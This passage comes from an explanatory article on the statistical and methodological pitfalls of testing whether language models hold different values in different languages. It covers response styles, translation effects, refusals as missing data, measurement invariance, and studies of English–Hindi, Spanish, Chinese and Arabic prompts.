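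The reason is that repeated answers were almost identical. Survey researchers measure the resulting loss of information with the design effect, 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of answers per question and ρ measures how strongly answers to the same question resemble each other. With 30 answers per question and a ρ of 0.985, the design effect is about 29.6. The 6,750 answers one model gave to 225 questions therefore contain about as much information as 228 independent answers.

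One analysis showed that the models responded differently to these particular questions in Russian, by about 3 percentage points on average, far more than they varied between repeated runs. The other could not establish whether the difference would hold for a new set of questions.

Varying the wording of a question also provides more information than sampling one wording repeatedly. *Clash of Languages* had 11 models write about 14 political topics in 16 languages, using ten different prompts for the neutral passages in each combination of model, language and topic. Differences among those ten passages accounted for 88% of the variation in where the models placed the neutral position. The share was the same when the researchers turned off random sampling, which suggests that the prompts caused the differences.

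Evaluators can handle this structure with a mixed-effects model, a form of regression that allows for groups of related answers. For English and Hindi, a basic version is

score = a + b × Hindi + u(q) + v(q) × Hindi + error

Hindi is 1 for a Hindi answer and 0 for an English one, and b is the average effect of Hindi. The random effect u(q) allows some questions to score higher than others in English, and v(q) allows the effect of Hindi to vary between questions. Leaving out v(q) assumes that Hindi changes every score by the same amount, which can make a result seem more certain than it is. Li and colleagues' regression allowed for differences between models but not between dilemmas, even though each dilemma could appear up to 36 times, so its very small p-values deserve some caution.

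A simpler method is to resample the questions. Levy Yeyati and colleagues repeatedly drew new sets of statements from their questionnaire and recalculated the difference between languages each time, to see whether it depended on a few statements. GPT-5.2 scored 1.7 points further left on economics in French than in English, and that difference remained after resampling. But across the models, five of the 18 economic statements accounted for 57% of the total movement between Spanish and English, so a slightly different questionnaire could have produced a different result.

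### When can an evaluator say that nothing changed?

A difference that isn't statistically significant may be zero, or the test may have been too small to detect it. Levy Yeyati and colleagues report that Weeber and colleagues (2026) found few significant differences between five European languages and concluded that models' political opinions largely transfer. A count of significant results can't support that conclusion by itself, because a weaker study would find even fewer.

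An equivalence test assumes that scores differ meaningfully between languages unless the evidence shows otherwise. Before collecting any answers, the evaluator chooses a margin, which is the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The evaluator can claim equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin. The evaluator can choose the margin by, for example, measuring how much rewording the English questions changes the scores.

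Suppose the margin is 5 points in either direction and the average difference between English and Hindi is 1 point. With the 10 questions from the earlier example, the interval runs from −4.9 to 6.9. It includes zero, so the evaluator can't claim a difference, and it extends beyond 5, so they can't claim equivalence either. With 100 questions, the interval runs from −0.9 to 2.9. This is entirely within the margin, so the evaluator can claim that any average difference is smaller than 5 points.

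As with bilinguals, changes in opposite directions can still cancel out in an average. In *Clash of Languages*, a general effect of language across all topics explained 1.0% of the variation, while topic-specific effects explained 6.4%. The evaluator therefore needs enough questions to test each topic separately.

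## Could translation, answer scales or prompt wording explain the difference?

Even a test with hundreds of questions can mislead if the questions or the answer scale work differently in the two languages. An evaluator has to check for this before treating a gap between the answers as a value shift.

### When a correct translation asks a different question

The usual check on a translation is back-translation. One translator puts the English question into Hindi, and a second, who hasn't seen the original, puts the Hindi back into English. If "children should help their parents" comes back as "children like to help their parents", the Hindi is probably wrong. International surveys often go further, with several translators comparing drafts and interviewers trying out the questions on native speakers.

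These checks catch errors, but a correct translation can still change the question. The British version of the European Values Study, a large survey of attitudes, includes a question about whether employers should prefer "British people" to immigrants when jobs are scarce. A German version about Germans works well for a survey of Germans, but a model that answers the two versions differently may only be responding to the change of country. To test the model's values, the evaluator should name the same country in both languages.

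Religious words raise a similar problem. In *AIPsychoBench* (2025), models' scores on questions about whether a person's self-worth depends on God's love were higher in Arabic than in English by 20.2% of the maximum score. The Arabic word for God may lead a model to draw on Islamic writing more than the English word does. Back-translation would not catch this, because the Arabic word is a correct translation.

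Wording also matters when the translation is not in doubt. In *Same Model, Different Politics?*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models the official English and Spanish versions of the Political Compass, which places respondents on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. On average, every model was economically left-wing and socially libertarian in both languages, but their exact positions changed. GPT-3.5 was 1.05 points further right on economics in Spanish, while GPT-4o was 0.28 points further left. As a result, GPT-3.5 was economically to the left of GPT-4o in English but to its right in Spanish.

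Each of these figures is an average over six prompts. One assigned the model no political identity, and the other five told it to answer as a supporter of an Argentine political tradition. On average, Mistral Large moved only 0.13 points to the right in Spanish, but it moved 1.75 points to the left with no assigned identity and 1.25 points to the right as a supporter of the centrist Radical party. A single statement could also account for a whole shift. GPT-5.2 moved 0.32 points to the right in Spanish, and one of the 18 economic statements alone contributed 0.36 points.

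In their later study of English, Spanish and French, Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested how much the translation mattered by replacing the official Spanish and French versions with new ones made from the English by DeepL, a machine translation system. This changed the wording of 55 of the 62 Spanish statements, but the results mostly held. With the official versions, 13 differences between languages had remained when the researchers resampled the statements, and 12 of those remained with the new translations.

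The researchers also reworded all three versions by translating each one into German and back. The table shows how much further right each model was on economics in Spanish than in English. Negative numbers mean the model was further left in Spanish. In this study, the models had no assigned identity.

| Model | Official Spanish, original English | Machine-translated Spanish, original English | Reworded Spanish, reworded English |
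|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.13 | 2.66 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | −0.06 | −0.63 | −1.91 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.09 | 0.25 | −1.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.00 | 0.59 | −1.47 |
| Mistral Large | −1.72 | −1.19 | −1.56 |

Rewording removed GPT-3.5's shift and gave three other models a shift to the left that they had not shown before. Much of this probably came from the English side. Four models' English scores moved 0.9 to 2.5 points to the right after rewording, which would make their Spanish answers look further left even if those answers had stayed the same. (The researchers collected the original and reworded answers in separate sessions, so something else may also have changed.)

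An evaluator who checks only the Spanish translation would miss this. If we use the effect of rewording the English as the margin for an equivalence test, most of the Spanish shifts in the first column are too small to count as differences. Mistral Large is the best candidate for a real difference, since it moved left in all three columns and on a second political questionnaire.

### Habits in using an answer scale

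A response style can create a gap if it differs between languages. People tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, a habit called acquiescence, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of about 10% for the effect. Models' response styles can differ from people's. In *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), people chose the ends of the scale for 27% of their answers, while GPT-5.4-mini did so for 2.4%. Every model in that study chose the midpoint at least as often as people did.

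If a model avoids the ends of the scale more in Hindi than in English, all its strong opinions will look milder in Hindi, and an evaluator might conclude that it is more moderate in that language. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large favour middle answers. The study also scored an imaginary model that always picks the exact midpoint, so any pattern in that model's results had to come from response style. An evaluator could adapt this method by moving every English answer towards the midpoint and checking whether this reproduces the Hindi scores.

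A scale without a midpoint still has this problem. The Political Compass offers only four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", but the score depends on how strongly the model agrees. On the first statement, changing "agree" to "strongly agree" moves the economic score 0.25 points to the left, even though the model still agrees with the statement. That is almost as large as GPT-4o's whole shift in Spanish.

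A better remedy is to include statements that express the opposite view. A model that values family duty should agree that adults owe their parents support and disagree that they owe them nothing, while a model that simply likes to agree will agree with both. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate the two tendencies with a simple calculation:

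trait = midpoint + (agreement with statements − agreement with their opposites) / 2

bias = (agreement with statements + agreement with their opposites) / 2 − midpoint

Here are some invented averages on a scale from 1 to 5, where the midpoint is 3.

| | Agreement with statements for family duty | Agreement with statements against it | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
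| Hindi, only the response style changes | 4.6 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| Hindi, both change | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 0.6 |

An evaluator who used only statements in favour of family duty would get both Hindi cases wrong. In the first case, the score rises from 4.0 to 4.6, although the model's priorities have not changed. In the second, it stays at 4.0 because the greater tendency to agree offsets a weaker commitment to family.

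Meyer and colleagues gave personality questionnaires to 56 models and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. Response bias accounted for 81 to 90% of the differences between models, but only 9 to 16% of the differences between people. Five models gave the same number for every statement. The researchers did not compare models across languages, and a bias that is the same in English and Hindi would cancel out when comparing a model's answers in the two languages. But evaluators can't assume it is the same, and the bias is so large that even a modest change in it between languages could look like a change in values.

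Another remedy is forced choice, in which the model picks between two statements, such as "adults should support their parents" and "adults should be free to live as they like". Neither acquiescence nor a dislike of extremes can affect the answer. The order of the statements can still sway the choice, so each should come first half the time. Forced choice also shows only relative preferences. If a model cared more about both family and freedom in Hindi, its choices might not change. This matters little in a test for value shifts, which concern only trade-offs.

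### Refusals can create a gap or hide one

Evaluators often drop refusals and average the remaining answers. This is harmless only if the missing answers would have resembled the ones that remain.

Suppose a test has 50 questions about work and 50 about religion. In both languages, the model's answers would average 70 on work and 30 on religion, for an overall average of 50. But in Hindi, the model refuses to answer 40 of the religion questions. The average of its remaining 60 answers is

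(50 × 70 + 10 × 30) / 60 ≈ 63

Dropping the refusals created a 13-point gap. The evaluator can remove it by comparing only questions the model answered in both languages, as *AIPsychoBench* does.

Matching questions this way can also hide a difference between languages. Suppose the model would have scored 10 instead of 30 on the 40 questions it refused in Hindi. The religion questions would then contain a large difference, but the evaluator has excluded the ones that would show it. To see how much the missing answers could matter, the evaluator can fill in the lowest and highest possible scores, here 0 and 100. The Hindi average could then be anywhere from 38 to 78, so the test gives very little information about the overall difference.

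Matching also fails if the model refuses only some of the time. Suppose that in either language it would answer one question with 80 half the time and 20 the other half, but in Hindi it refuses whenever it would have said 20. Its remaining Hindi answers average 80, compared with 50 in English, even though the question appears in both sets.

Refusals probably don't explain the political shifts in Spanish and French, because Levy Yeyati and colleagues got usable answers from 3,711 of 3,720 requests. But in the March test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to give scores in Hindi. No calculation can recover those scores, so the evaluator would have to ask again in milder words.

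### Finding questions that work differently

Translation faults and response styles both break measurement invariance, the condition that the same value produces the same score in both languages. Suppose three models weight family duty at 2, 5 and 8 out of 10, and each model's weight is the same in English and Hindi. The table shows their scores on one question in English and in two Hindi translations.

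| | Weight of 2 | Weight of 5 | Weight of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40 | 55 | 70 |
| Hindi, harsher wording | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| Hindi, wording that captures the value poorly | 35 | 42.5 | 50 |

With the harsher wording, every score falls by 10 points, but the differences between models stay the same. Psychologists call this metric invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from strong invariance, which also requires the starting points to match. Metric invariance lets an evaluator compare the gaps between models in each language, but comparing one model's English score with its Hindi score requires strong invariance. The poor wording lacks even metric invariance, and it would make the three models look more alike in Hindi than they are.

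Nobody knows the true weights, so evaluators compare questions with one another. Suppose a model's scores on four questions about family duty are 4, 5, 3 and 28 points lower in Hindi. The average gap is 10 points, but it falls to 4 without the last question. That question probably shows item bias, meaning that its scores differ between languages for reasons unrelated to the value. This conclusion holds only if the other three questions are unbiased. If all four translations made family duty sound equally harsh, their scores would fall by similar amounts and the result would look like a value shift.

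In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) looked for item bias in translated tests of maths and general knowledge, using about 100 models. They estimated each question's difficulty in each language based on which models answered it correctly. They then adjusted for the overall difficulty of the language, using the questions whose difficulty had changed least. After this adjustment, 48.3% of the maths questions and 31.8% of the knowledge questions were still significantly harder or easier than in English. If a model had a 50% chance of answering one of these questions correctly in English, its chance in the other language would typically be about 88% if the question had become easier, or 12% if it had become harder.

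These questions have correct answers, and the models were all fairly small, so the percentages may not apply to value judgments by current systems. A biased question may also be well translated, if the models learned the relevant fact mainly from English text. But Dhar and colleagues found that difficulty was more stable for science and medicine than for subjects such as the humanities. Questions about family and religion depend even more on culture, so there is little reason to expect them to translate better.

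Strict invariance may be too much to require. *GYROval* reports that even the human survey index behind one of its value scales fails the test across countries, and that the index's creator rejects the requirement. A result that fails the test can still be useful, but the evaluator should check whether the gap remains after removing the biased questions.

### What is the population?

Sühr and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They argue that a questionnaire designed for humans can produce a score for a model even if the model lacks the trait being measured. Psychologists calibrate each questionnaire on a particular group of people, using factor analysis to find which answers rise and fall together across that group. If people who are strict about one family duty tend to be strict about others, their answers may reflect a single underlying value, but models' answers need not follow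 the same pattern.

This objection is strongest against claims that a model is more conservative or more agreeable than people. Comparing a model's answers in English and Hindi only requires that the questions measure the same thing about the model in both languages, even if "family duty" means something different for the model than for a person.

But testing even that requires a population whose values differ, which repeated samples from one model can't provide. Meyer and colleagues treated each of their 56 models as one respondent, and acknowledged that it is an open question what counts as an individual model. Differences between models may also come mostly from response bias, as they did in that study.

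For a comparison between languages, it might be better to use one model under many instructions as the population. The evaluator could tell the model to give family duty little, moderate or a lot of weight, then ask the same questions in English and Hindi. If the scores rise by the same amount in both languages, the questions are equally sensitive to the value in both. The instructions should stay in one language, and the evaluator should confirm that the model follows them whether the questions are in English or Hindi. This tests the questionnaire rather than the model, because the evaluator sets the values.

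### Polyglots or multitudes?

Labat and colleagues tested translation and prompt format together in a study of whether models behave like polyglots, with the same opinions in every language, or like many monolingual models.

The researchers took their questions from the European Values Study, so human translators had prepared every version. They used 24 questions with five answer options each, in Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. They also varied parts of the prompt that shouldn't matter, listing the answers in all 120 possible orders, labelling them with letters or numbers, and ending the prompt with nothing, a space or a new line. This produced 120 × 8 × 2 × 3 = 5,760 variants of each question.

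At this stage, the researchers began by testing more than thirty models on ten questions. They kept only the seven that gave their most common answer over 40% of the time, twice the rate expected from guessing. These were four versions of Qwen2.5, two of Llama 3.1, and Mistral Nemo. Across all 24 questions, even the most consistent model, the largest Llama, gave its most common answer to only 59% of variants. The figure rose to 77% when the researchers merged "agree strongly" with "agree" and did the same for disagreement.

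With answers this unstable, a difference between two languages could easily be more of the same noise. Labat and colleagues therefore calculated mutual information, which measures how much easier it is to predict the answer once the language is known. It starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is the share of prompts that produce each answer. Entropy is 0 if the model always gives the same answer, and 1 if it gives two answers equally often. Mutual information is the entropy of the answers pooled across languages minus the average entropy within a language.

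In each invented case below, half the prompts are in English and half in German, and a model agrees with a statement in 60% of all prompts.

| Agrees in English | Agrees in German | Overall entropy | Average entropy within a language | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 80% | 40% | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| 100% | 20% | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.61 |

In the first case, the model is indecisive for reasons unrelated to the language. In the last, it behaves much more like a group of different people.

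Among the seven real models, the labels and the end of the prompt made little difference. Language provided between 0.19 and 0.35 bits of information about the answer, and the order of the options provided between 0.21 and 0.26. Order provided more than language for four of the seven. But there were 120 orders and only eight languages, and a variable with many values can look informative by chance because each value has fewer answers behind it. The researchers therefore normalised the results:

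normalised mutual information = 2 × mutual information / (entropy of the answers + entropy of the variable)

For all seven models, language was more informative about the answer than order was, with normalised scores of 0.08 to 0.15 for language and 0.05 to 0.06 for order.

The formula may exaggerate language's lead over option order, because it penalises order heavily for having so many values. A rough calculation suggests that chance would add only 0.03 to 0.06 bits to the figure for order, and almost nothing to the figure for language. After subtracting this, language still affects the answers at least as much as option order does for every model, though for some models the difference could be very small.

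The size of the effect depended strongly on the question. The table shows the four statements on which language mattered most, followed by the four on which it mattered least. The last three columns count the most common answer from each model in each language, for a total of 56 answers per statement.

| Statement | Mutual information with language | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
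| You need a job to develop your talents fully | 0.56 | 31 | 16 | 9 |
| Caring for a seriously ill parent is mainly the adult child's duty | 0.43 | 34 | 12 | 10 |
| Work should always come before spare time | 0.39 | 12 | 12 | 32 |
| Having children is a duty to society | 0.38 | 8 | 18 | 30 |
| There are more important things than protecting the environment | 0.16 | 0 | 2 | 54 |
| Homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples | 0.15 | 55 | 1 | 0 |
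| I would give part of my income to prevent pollution | 0.14 | 55 | 1 | 0 |
| Men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 56 |

The models' answers were consistent across languages on discrimination and the environment, but varied more on work and family. For example, the smaller Llama model mostly agreed in three languages that adult children should care for a sick parent, and mostly disagreed in the other five. Labat and colleagues suggest this is because developers train models to avoid harm, which covers sexism and pollution but has little bearing on whether work should come before leisure. Alternatively, this training may carry over incompletely from one language to another.

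Using human translators makes crude translation errors unlikely, but each question had only one wording in each language. The measured effect of German therefore includes the effect of the particular German wording. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test paraphrases, and the Political Compass results show how much wording can affect answers.

The seven models are also open-weight models from 2024. The researchers recorded the letter or number that each model gave the highest probability of coming next, rather than letting it write a reply. Answers taken this way sometimes differ from what a model says when it answers freely, and the model can't refuse. The study is good evidence that prompt format alone doesn't explain the differences between languages, but it can't show whether current models would differ on the same questions.

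### When clearer instructions narrow the gap

A model may also give different judgments because it understands the task better in some languages than in others. In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had ten leading models judge whether answers to 4,750 questions about public issues reflected appropriate values. The questions covered 14 languages, and native speakers had already judged the same answers. In one condition, the models received only a definition of appropriate values. In the other, they received a rubric listing specific things to check, such as whether the answer presented only one side of a disputed issue.

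The rubric improved every model's overall accuracy. It also reduced the difference between the best and worst languages for seven of the ten models. For GPT-5.2, it fell from 26.4 to 15.5 percentage points, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro from 16.3 to 10.6. If a model does badly in one language until someone explains the standard in detail, the problem is probably competence rather than different values.

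However, the improvement could also occur if a model applied a different standard in each language, because the rubric would replace those standards with one. The rubric also changed how strict the models were. With it, the share of appropriate answers GPT-5.2 accepted fell from 92% to 37%, while the share of inappropriate answers it caught rose from 58% to 95%. Its accuracy rose from 57% to 79% in Chinese but fell from 83% to 68% in Spanish, so the gap between languages narrowed partly because the model did worse in its best language.

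The difference between languages grew for Qwen 3.5 Plus, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1. Each language also had its own questions, so some of the differences may reflect harder questions in one language. A clearer test would use the same questions and answers in every language and ask each model to explain the standard before applying it. If a model explained the standard correctly in both languages but still judged the same answer differently, poor understanding of the standard would be a much less likely cause.

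## Is the model answering for itself or for the speaker it infers from the language?

Someone who writes to a chatbot in Arabic probably comes from an Arabic-speaking country. A model may infer this and fit its answer to that person, much as bilingual students in Hong Kong behaved differently with interviewers of different ethnicities. Its answers could then differ between languages even if its own priorities stay the same.

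A simple formula describes this kind of adaptation:

answer = (1 − w) × own view + w × expected view of the person asking

Here w is how far the model adapts to its audience, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Suppose w is 0.5 and the model's own view of abortion scores 60 in every language. If it expects an English speaker to say 60 and an Arabic speaker to say 30, it will answer 60 in English and 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 30 = 45 in Arabic. These are the same invented scores as before, but this time the model's own view is the same in both languages.

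### How to fix the audience

To test this explanation, an evaluator can tell the model where the user lives and then vary the language. The table shows the results to expect under different causes if the gap was 15 points when no country was stated.

| Invented pattern | English, user in Egypt | Arabic, user in Egypt | English, user in Britain | Arabic, user in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language matters only as a clue to the country | 45 | 45 | 60 | 60 |
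| Language matters only in other ways | 60 | 45 | 60 | 45 |
| Both | 51 | 45 | 60 | 54 |

In the last row, stating the country reduces the gap between languages from 15 points to 6, so the country the model infers explains 1 − 6/15 = 60% of the original gap. The test needs mismatched cases, such as an Arabic speaker in Britain, because telling a model that an Arabic speaker lives in Egypt mostly repeats what it would have inferred anyway.

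If a gap remains, the model's inference about the user's country can't fully explain it. But translation, response style or weak Arabic could still cause it. The model may also be inferring other things about the user, since an Arabic speaker in Leeds is more likely than an English speaker there to be an immigrant or a Muslim. The evaluator can describe the user in more detail to see whether the gap shrinks further.

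The model might also adapt more in one language than in the other. Suppose w, the weight it gives local opinion against its own judgment, is 0.2 in English and 0.5 in Arabic. For a user in Egypt, the model answers 54 in English and 45 in Arabic, but for a user in Britain it answers 60 in both. If this pattern held across many questions and tasks, it would be a value shift, because the model would be giving local opinion more weight in Arabic.

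How the prompt mentions the country also matters. "The user lives in Egypt" gives the model information about its audience, while "answer as an Egyptian" assigns it a role. If the gap between languages disappears under the second prompt, that doesn't show that the model was adapting to its audience before, because answering as someone else would also hide a real change in the model's own values.

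*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compared several such prompts using 101 questions from the World Values Survey. Four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered for 13 pairings of a language and a country. The prompts either relied on language alone, stated the user's country, told the model to answer as a person from that country, or asked it to predict how such a person would answer. The 21,008 results amount to one for each combination of model, question, pairing and prompt, so the study had little protection against random variation on any single question.

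Mentioning a country generally moved answers more than language alone did, though not always towards the views of people there. For three of the four models, asking for a prediction brought the answers closest to the survey data. Stating the user's country, or asking the model to play a person from it, had weaker or less stable effects. The models therefore seem to contain more information about national opinion than their answers to a user from that country reflect. This counts against the idea that they simply give users the views of their compatriots. They could still be adapting to an inaccurate picture of the user, which a comparison with survey data would not show.

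### Language against a stated culture

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté compared language with a stated culture on a much larger scale. They tested ten models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 39 questions from the World Values Survey and 24 from a survey by Geert Hofstede, a social psychologist who compared national cultures on dimensions such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. They paired each of 11 languages with one country, for example Hindi with India, and ran every prompt 12 times. First-language speakers checked the translations.

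The researchers also tried asking the questions without specifying a perspective, but the models alternated between answering as people and answering as AI systems. GPT-4 sometimes rated leisure time as very important, and sometimes as not at all important because an AI doesn't need any. The researchers left these answers out of their main analysis. In the remaining language-only prompts, they asked the models to reply "from the perspective of a human", so even those answers don't show what the models would say for themselves.

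The other prompts asked for the perspective of, say, an Indian person, either in Hindi or in English. The table gives averages over the ten models. Spread is the standard deviation of the answers across countries divided by the mean of those answers. The match on each question is the correlation across countries between the models' answers and people's answers. The match with a country's profile shows whether a model told to represent a country ranks the questions as people there do.

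| Measure | Local language only | Local language and stated culture | English and stated culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread, World Values Survey | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Spread, Hofstede | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Match on each question, World Values Survey | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Match on each dimension, Hofstede | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Match with the country's profile, World Values Survey | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

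Changing the language moved answers about as much as stating a culture in English did, but the shifts matched real differences between countries much less closely. Language must affect answers in some way other than by hinting at the user's country, because it still made a difference when the prompt stated the culture. Translating those prompts into the local language lowered the match from 0.53 to 0.28 on Hofstede's dimensions and from 0.44 to 0.38 on the World Values Survey.

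Translation may be part of the explanation. The English version of one question asks about "having casual sex", while the official German version refers to frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships. Survey respondents in Germany read the German wording too, so it could shift their answers and the models' in the same direction, making the match between them look better than it should.

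The models' answers resembled those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, whatever the prompt. When the models were asked in Arabic with no stated culture, their answers correlated at 0.69 with Americans' answers and only 0.26 with Egyptians'. Asking in English for an Arab person's perspective raised the correlation with Egyptians' answers to 0.48. Answers to prompts in Russian correlated at 0.77 with Dutch people's answers and 0.23 with Russians'.

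On some moral questions, language alone had little effect on the models' answers. People's average views on whether homosexuality is justifiable differ greatly between countries, with a spread of 0.59. The models' answers had a spread of 0.10 when only the language changed and 0.29 when English prompts stated the culture. For abortion, the spreads were 0.45 for people, 0.07 for language alone and 0.18 for a stated culture in English. The models evidently associated these countries with different views, but their answers reflected little of this when language was the only clue. Their answers may have reflected it more on other topics. For the importance of religion, the match between models and people was 0.55 with language alone.

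Rigouts Terryn and Bulté asked for other countries' perspectives only in English. They did not, for example, ask for an American perspective in Russian. Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, tested mismatches in both English and Chinese. They gave Hofstede's questions to six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, in each language, with prompts that specified an American perspective, a Chinese perspective or neither. They then measured how far the models' scores were from each country's published scores. The table converts their totals into the average distance per model and dimension, on a scale of roughly 0 to 100.

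| Distance from | Stated perspective | English prompt | Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None | 18.2 | 24.1 |
| United States | American | 19.0 | 23.8 |
| China | None | 37.5 | 31.8 |
| China | Chinese | 26.3 | 29.4 |

Without a stated perspective, the models' answers were 5.9 points further from the United States in Chinese than in English. Stating an American perspective reduced this gap only to 4.8 points, or by about a fifth. With a Chinese perspective, the answers were closer to China in English than in Chinese. Neither result fits the idea that language matters mainly as a clue to the user's country.

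However, Luther and Brown had changed the questions to ask what "the average person" feels, because this made the models more likely to answer. A model may reasonably interpret that phrase in Chinese as meaning an average Chinese person, even though the question doesn't mention China. The distances are also uncertain. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté point out that Hofstede's published scores include adjustments of unknown size, so absolute scores can't be compared. Luther and Brown chose their own adjustments, and other adjustments would have given different distances.

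### Why studies of English and Chinese disagree

For their 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, Lu, Song and Zhang asked OpenAI's GPT and ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, the same questions in English and Chinese. According to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*, both models emphasised the group more in Chinese and the individual more in English. Their Chinese answers also gave more weight to context, for example when explaining someone's behaviour.

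GPT's advice also changed with the language. When researchers asked it to help an insurance company choose between a slogan about "your future" and one about "your family's future", it leaned towards the family slogan in Chinese and the individual one in English. GPT may value family more in Chinese, but a company that asks in Chinese is probably selling to Chinese customers, and the family slogan may be better marketing for them. Naming the customers' country in both languages would help separate these explanations.

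*Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reached a very different conclusion. The study compared American and Chinese models on eight tasks in English and Chinese, collecting 100 replies for each combination of model origin, language and task. GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 handled the text and described pictures, while separate models from the same companies generated images. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the American and Chinese models.

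| Measure | Expected in Chinese, based on people | English prompt | Chinese prompt | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in a generated landscape | More | 8.91 | 10.71 | As expected |
| Objects mentioned when describing a picture | More | 10.90 | 10.06 | Opposite |
| Blaming an individual for a problem at work | Less | 4.74 | 4.68 | As expected |
| Blaming the group or situation | More | 2.93 | 3.05 | As expected |
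| Pairing things by relationship | More | 7.04 | 7.10 | No clear difference |
| How often to feel excited, ideally | Less | 4.52 | 4.12 | As expected |
| How often to feel calm, ideally | More | 4.93 | 4.72 | Opposite |

Hu and colleagues argue that changing the language does not switch a model between stable cultural outlooks, and that models have an unstable "machine culture" of their own. A model's country of origin also predicted its answers poorly. People in East Asia tend to pair a seagull with the sky, because seagulls fly in it, while Americans tend to pair the seagull with a dog, because both are animals. Yet GPT-4o, an American model, made more pairings based on relationships, such as seagull and sky, than the Chinese model ERNIE, with an average score of 8.10 against 6.04.

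Language had a large effect on both models' scores for this task, but in opposite directions, so the effects cancelled out in the average. ERNIE's score fell from 6.78 in English to 5.30 in Chinese, the reverse of the human pattern. The published averages imply that GPT-4o's score rose from about 7.3 to 8.9, consistent with the human pattern.

The result for calm feelings may come from response style. The models rated both excitement and calm higher in English than in Chinese. They rated calm above excitement by 0.41 points in English and 0.60 in Chinese, so the relative importance of calm was slightly greater in Chinese, as expected. But ERNIE gave calm feelings an average rating of 5, the maximum, in all 100 English replies, so its score could not have been higher. Hu and colleagues attribute this to training that makes a model relentlessly positive. The number of objects in a description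 could also reflect longer English replies rather than greater attention to context.

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that models put more weight on the situation when explaining behaviour in Chinese, although Hu and colleagues found only a small difference. Many of their other tasks differed. Lu, Song and Zhang concentrated on group loyalty and styles of reasoning, while Hu and colleagues also tested emotions and pictures. A model could have consistent tendencies in one area but not in another.

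The choice of questions may also matter. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, criticised the *Nature Human Behaviour* paper for testing only two models, with only 4 to 12 items per task. They ran similar tests on eight models, with 30 to 60 items per experiment, and found no consistent effect of language. Some models did change on some tasks. For example, GPT-4.1 showed a significant effect in two of the four main experiments.

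Sun and Wang did not have the original questions and wrote new ones, so this was not an exact replication. They also required the models to justify their answers. In the experiment on explaining behaviour, they told the models to respond as an "average Chinese person" in both languages. This partly fixed the perspective, so the lack of an overall effect there can't show that language alone has no effect. Three models still responded differently in English and Chinese, which a guess about the speaker's nationality would not easily explain.

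*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) used 281 statements from the debating website Kialo, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned", instead of survey questions. GPT-4.1, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 considered arguments for and against each statement, then agreed or disagreed. The researchers took each model's most common answer from five runs and scored it from −2 to 2 on the relevant Hofstede dimensions.

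Most of the 24 comparisons between English and Chinese, one for each model and dimension, showed no statistically significant difference. GPT-4.1 scored higher for emphasis on the long term in Chinese (0.64) than in English (0.18). DeepSeek-R1's score for acceptance of hierarchy fell from −0.22 in English to −0.43 in Chinese. Surveys find more acceptance of hierarchy in China than in the United States, so matching Chinese opinion would have raised the score.

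These small differences are weak evidence that language has no effect, since the long-term dimension had only 24 statements. The translations came from Google Translate, and no Chinese speaker checked them. Negru and colleagues also conclude that models reflect the culture of the country that developed them. But for that comparison they used only statements on which the American and Chinese models had disagreed, which makes the two groups look further apart than they are. They also questioned each group in its own country's main language, so language could explain part of the difference.

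### When advice assumes a place

People who ask for advice often leave out where they live, so a model has to guess or give a general answer. For *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) wrote 20 questions on subjects such as health, business and education, none of which referred to any culture. Five small or medium-sized models answered each question ten times in English, Chinese, Hindi, Hebrew, Swahili and Brazilian Portuguese, giving 6,000 replies.

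The researchers translated the replies into English and asked a second AI model to assign each one to a culture. It usually chose the culture associated with the original language. This fits the inferred-audience explanation, since a model that assumes a Hindi speaker is in India may mention Indian schools or prices. But the only options were specific cultures, such as Western, Indian or Chinese, so the second model had to assign even neutral replies to one of them. It may also have recognised traces of the original language in the translations.

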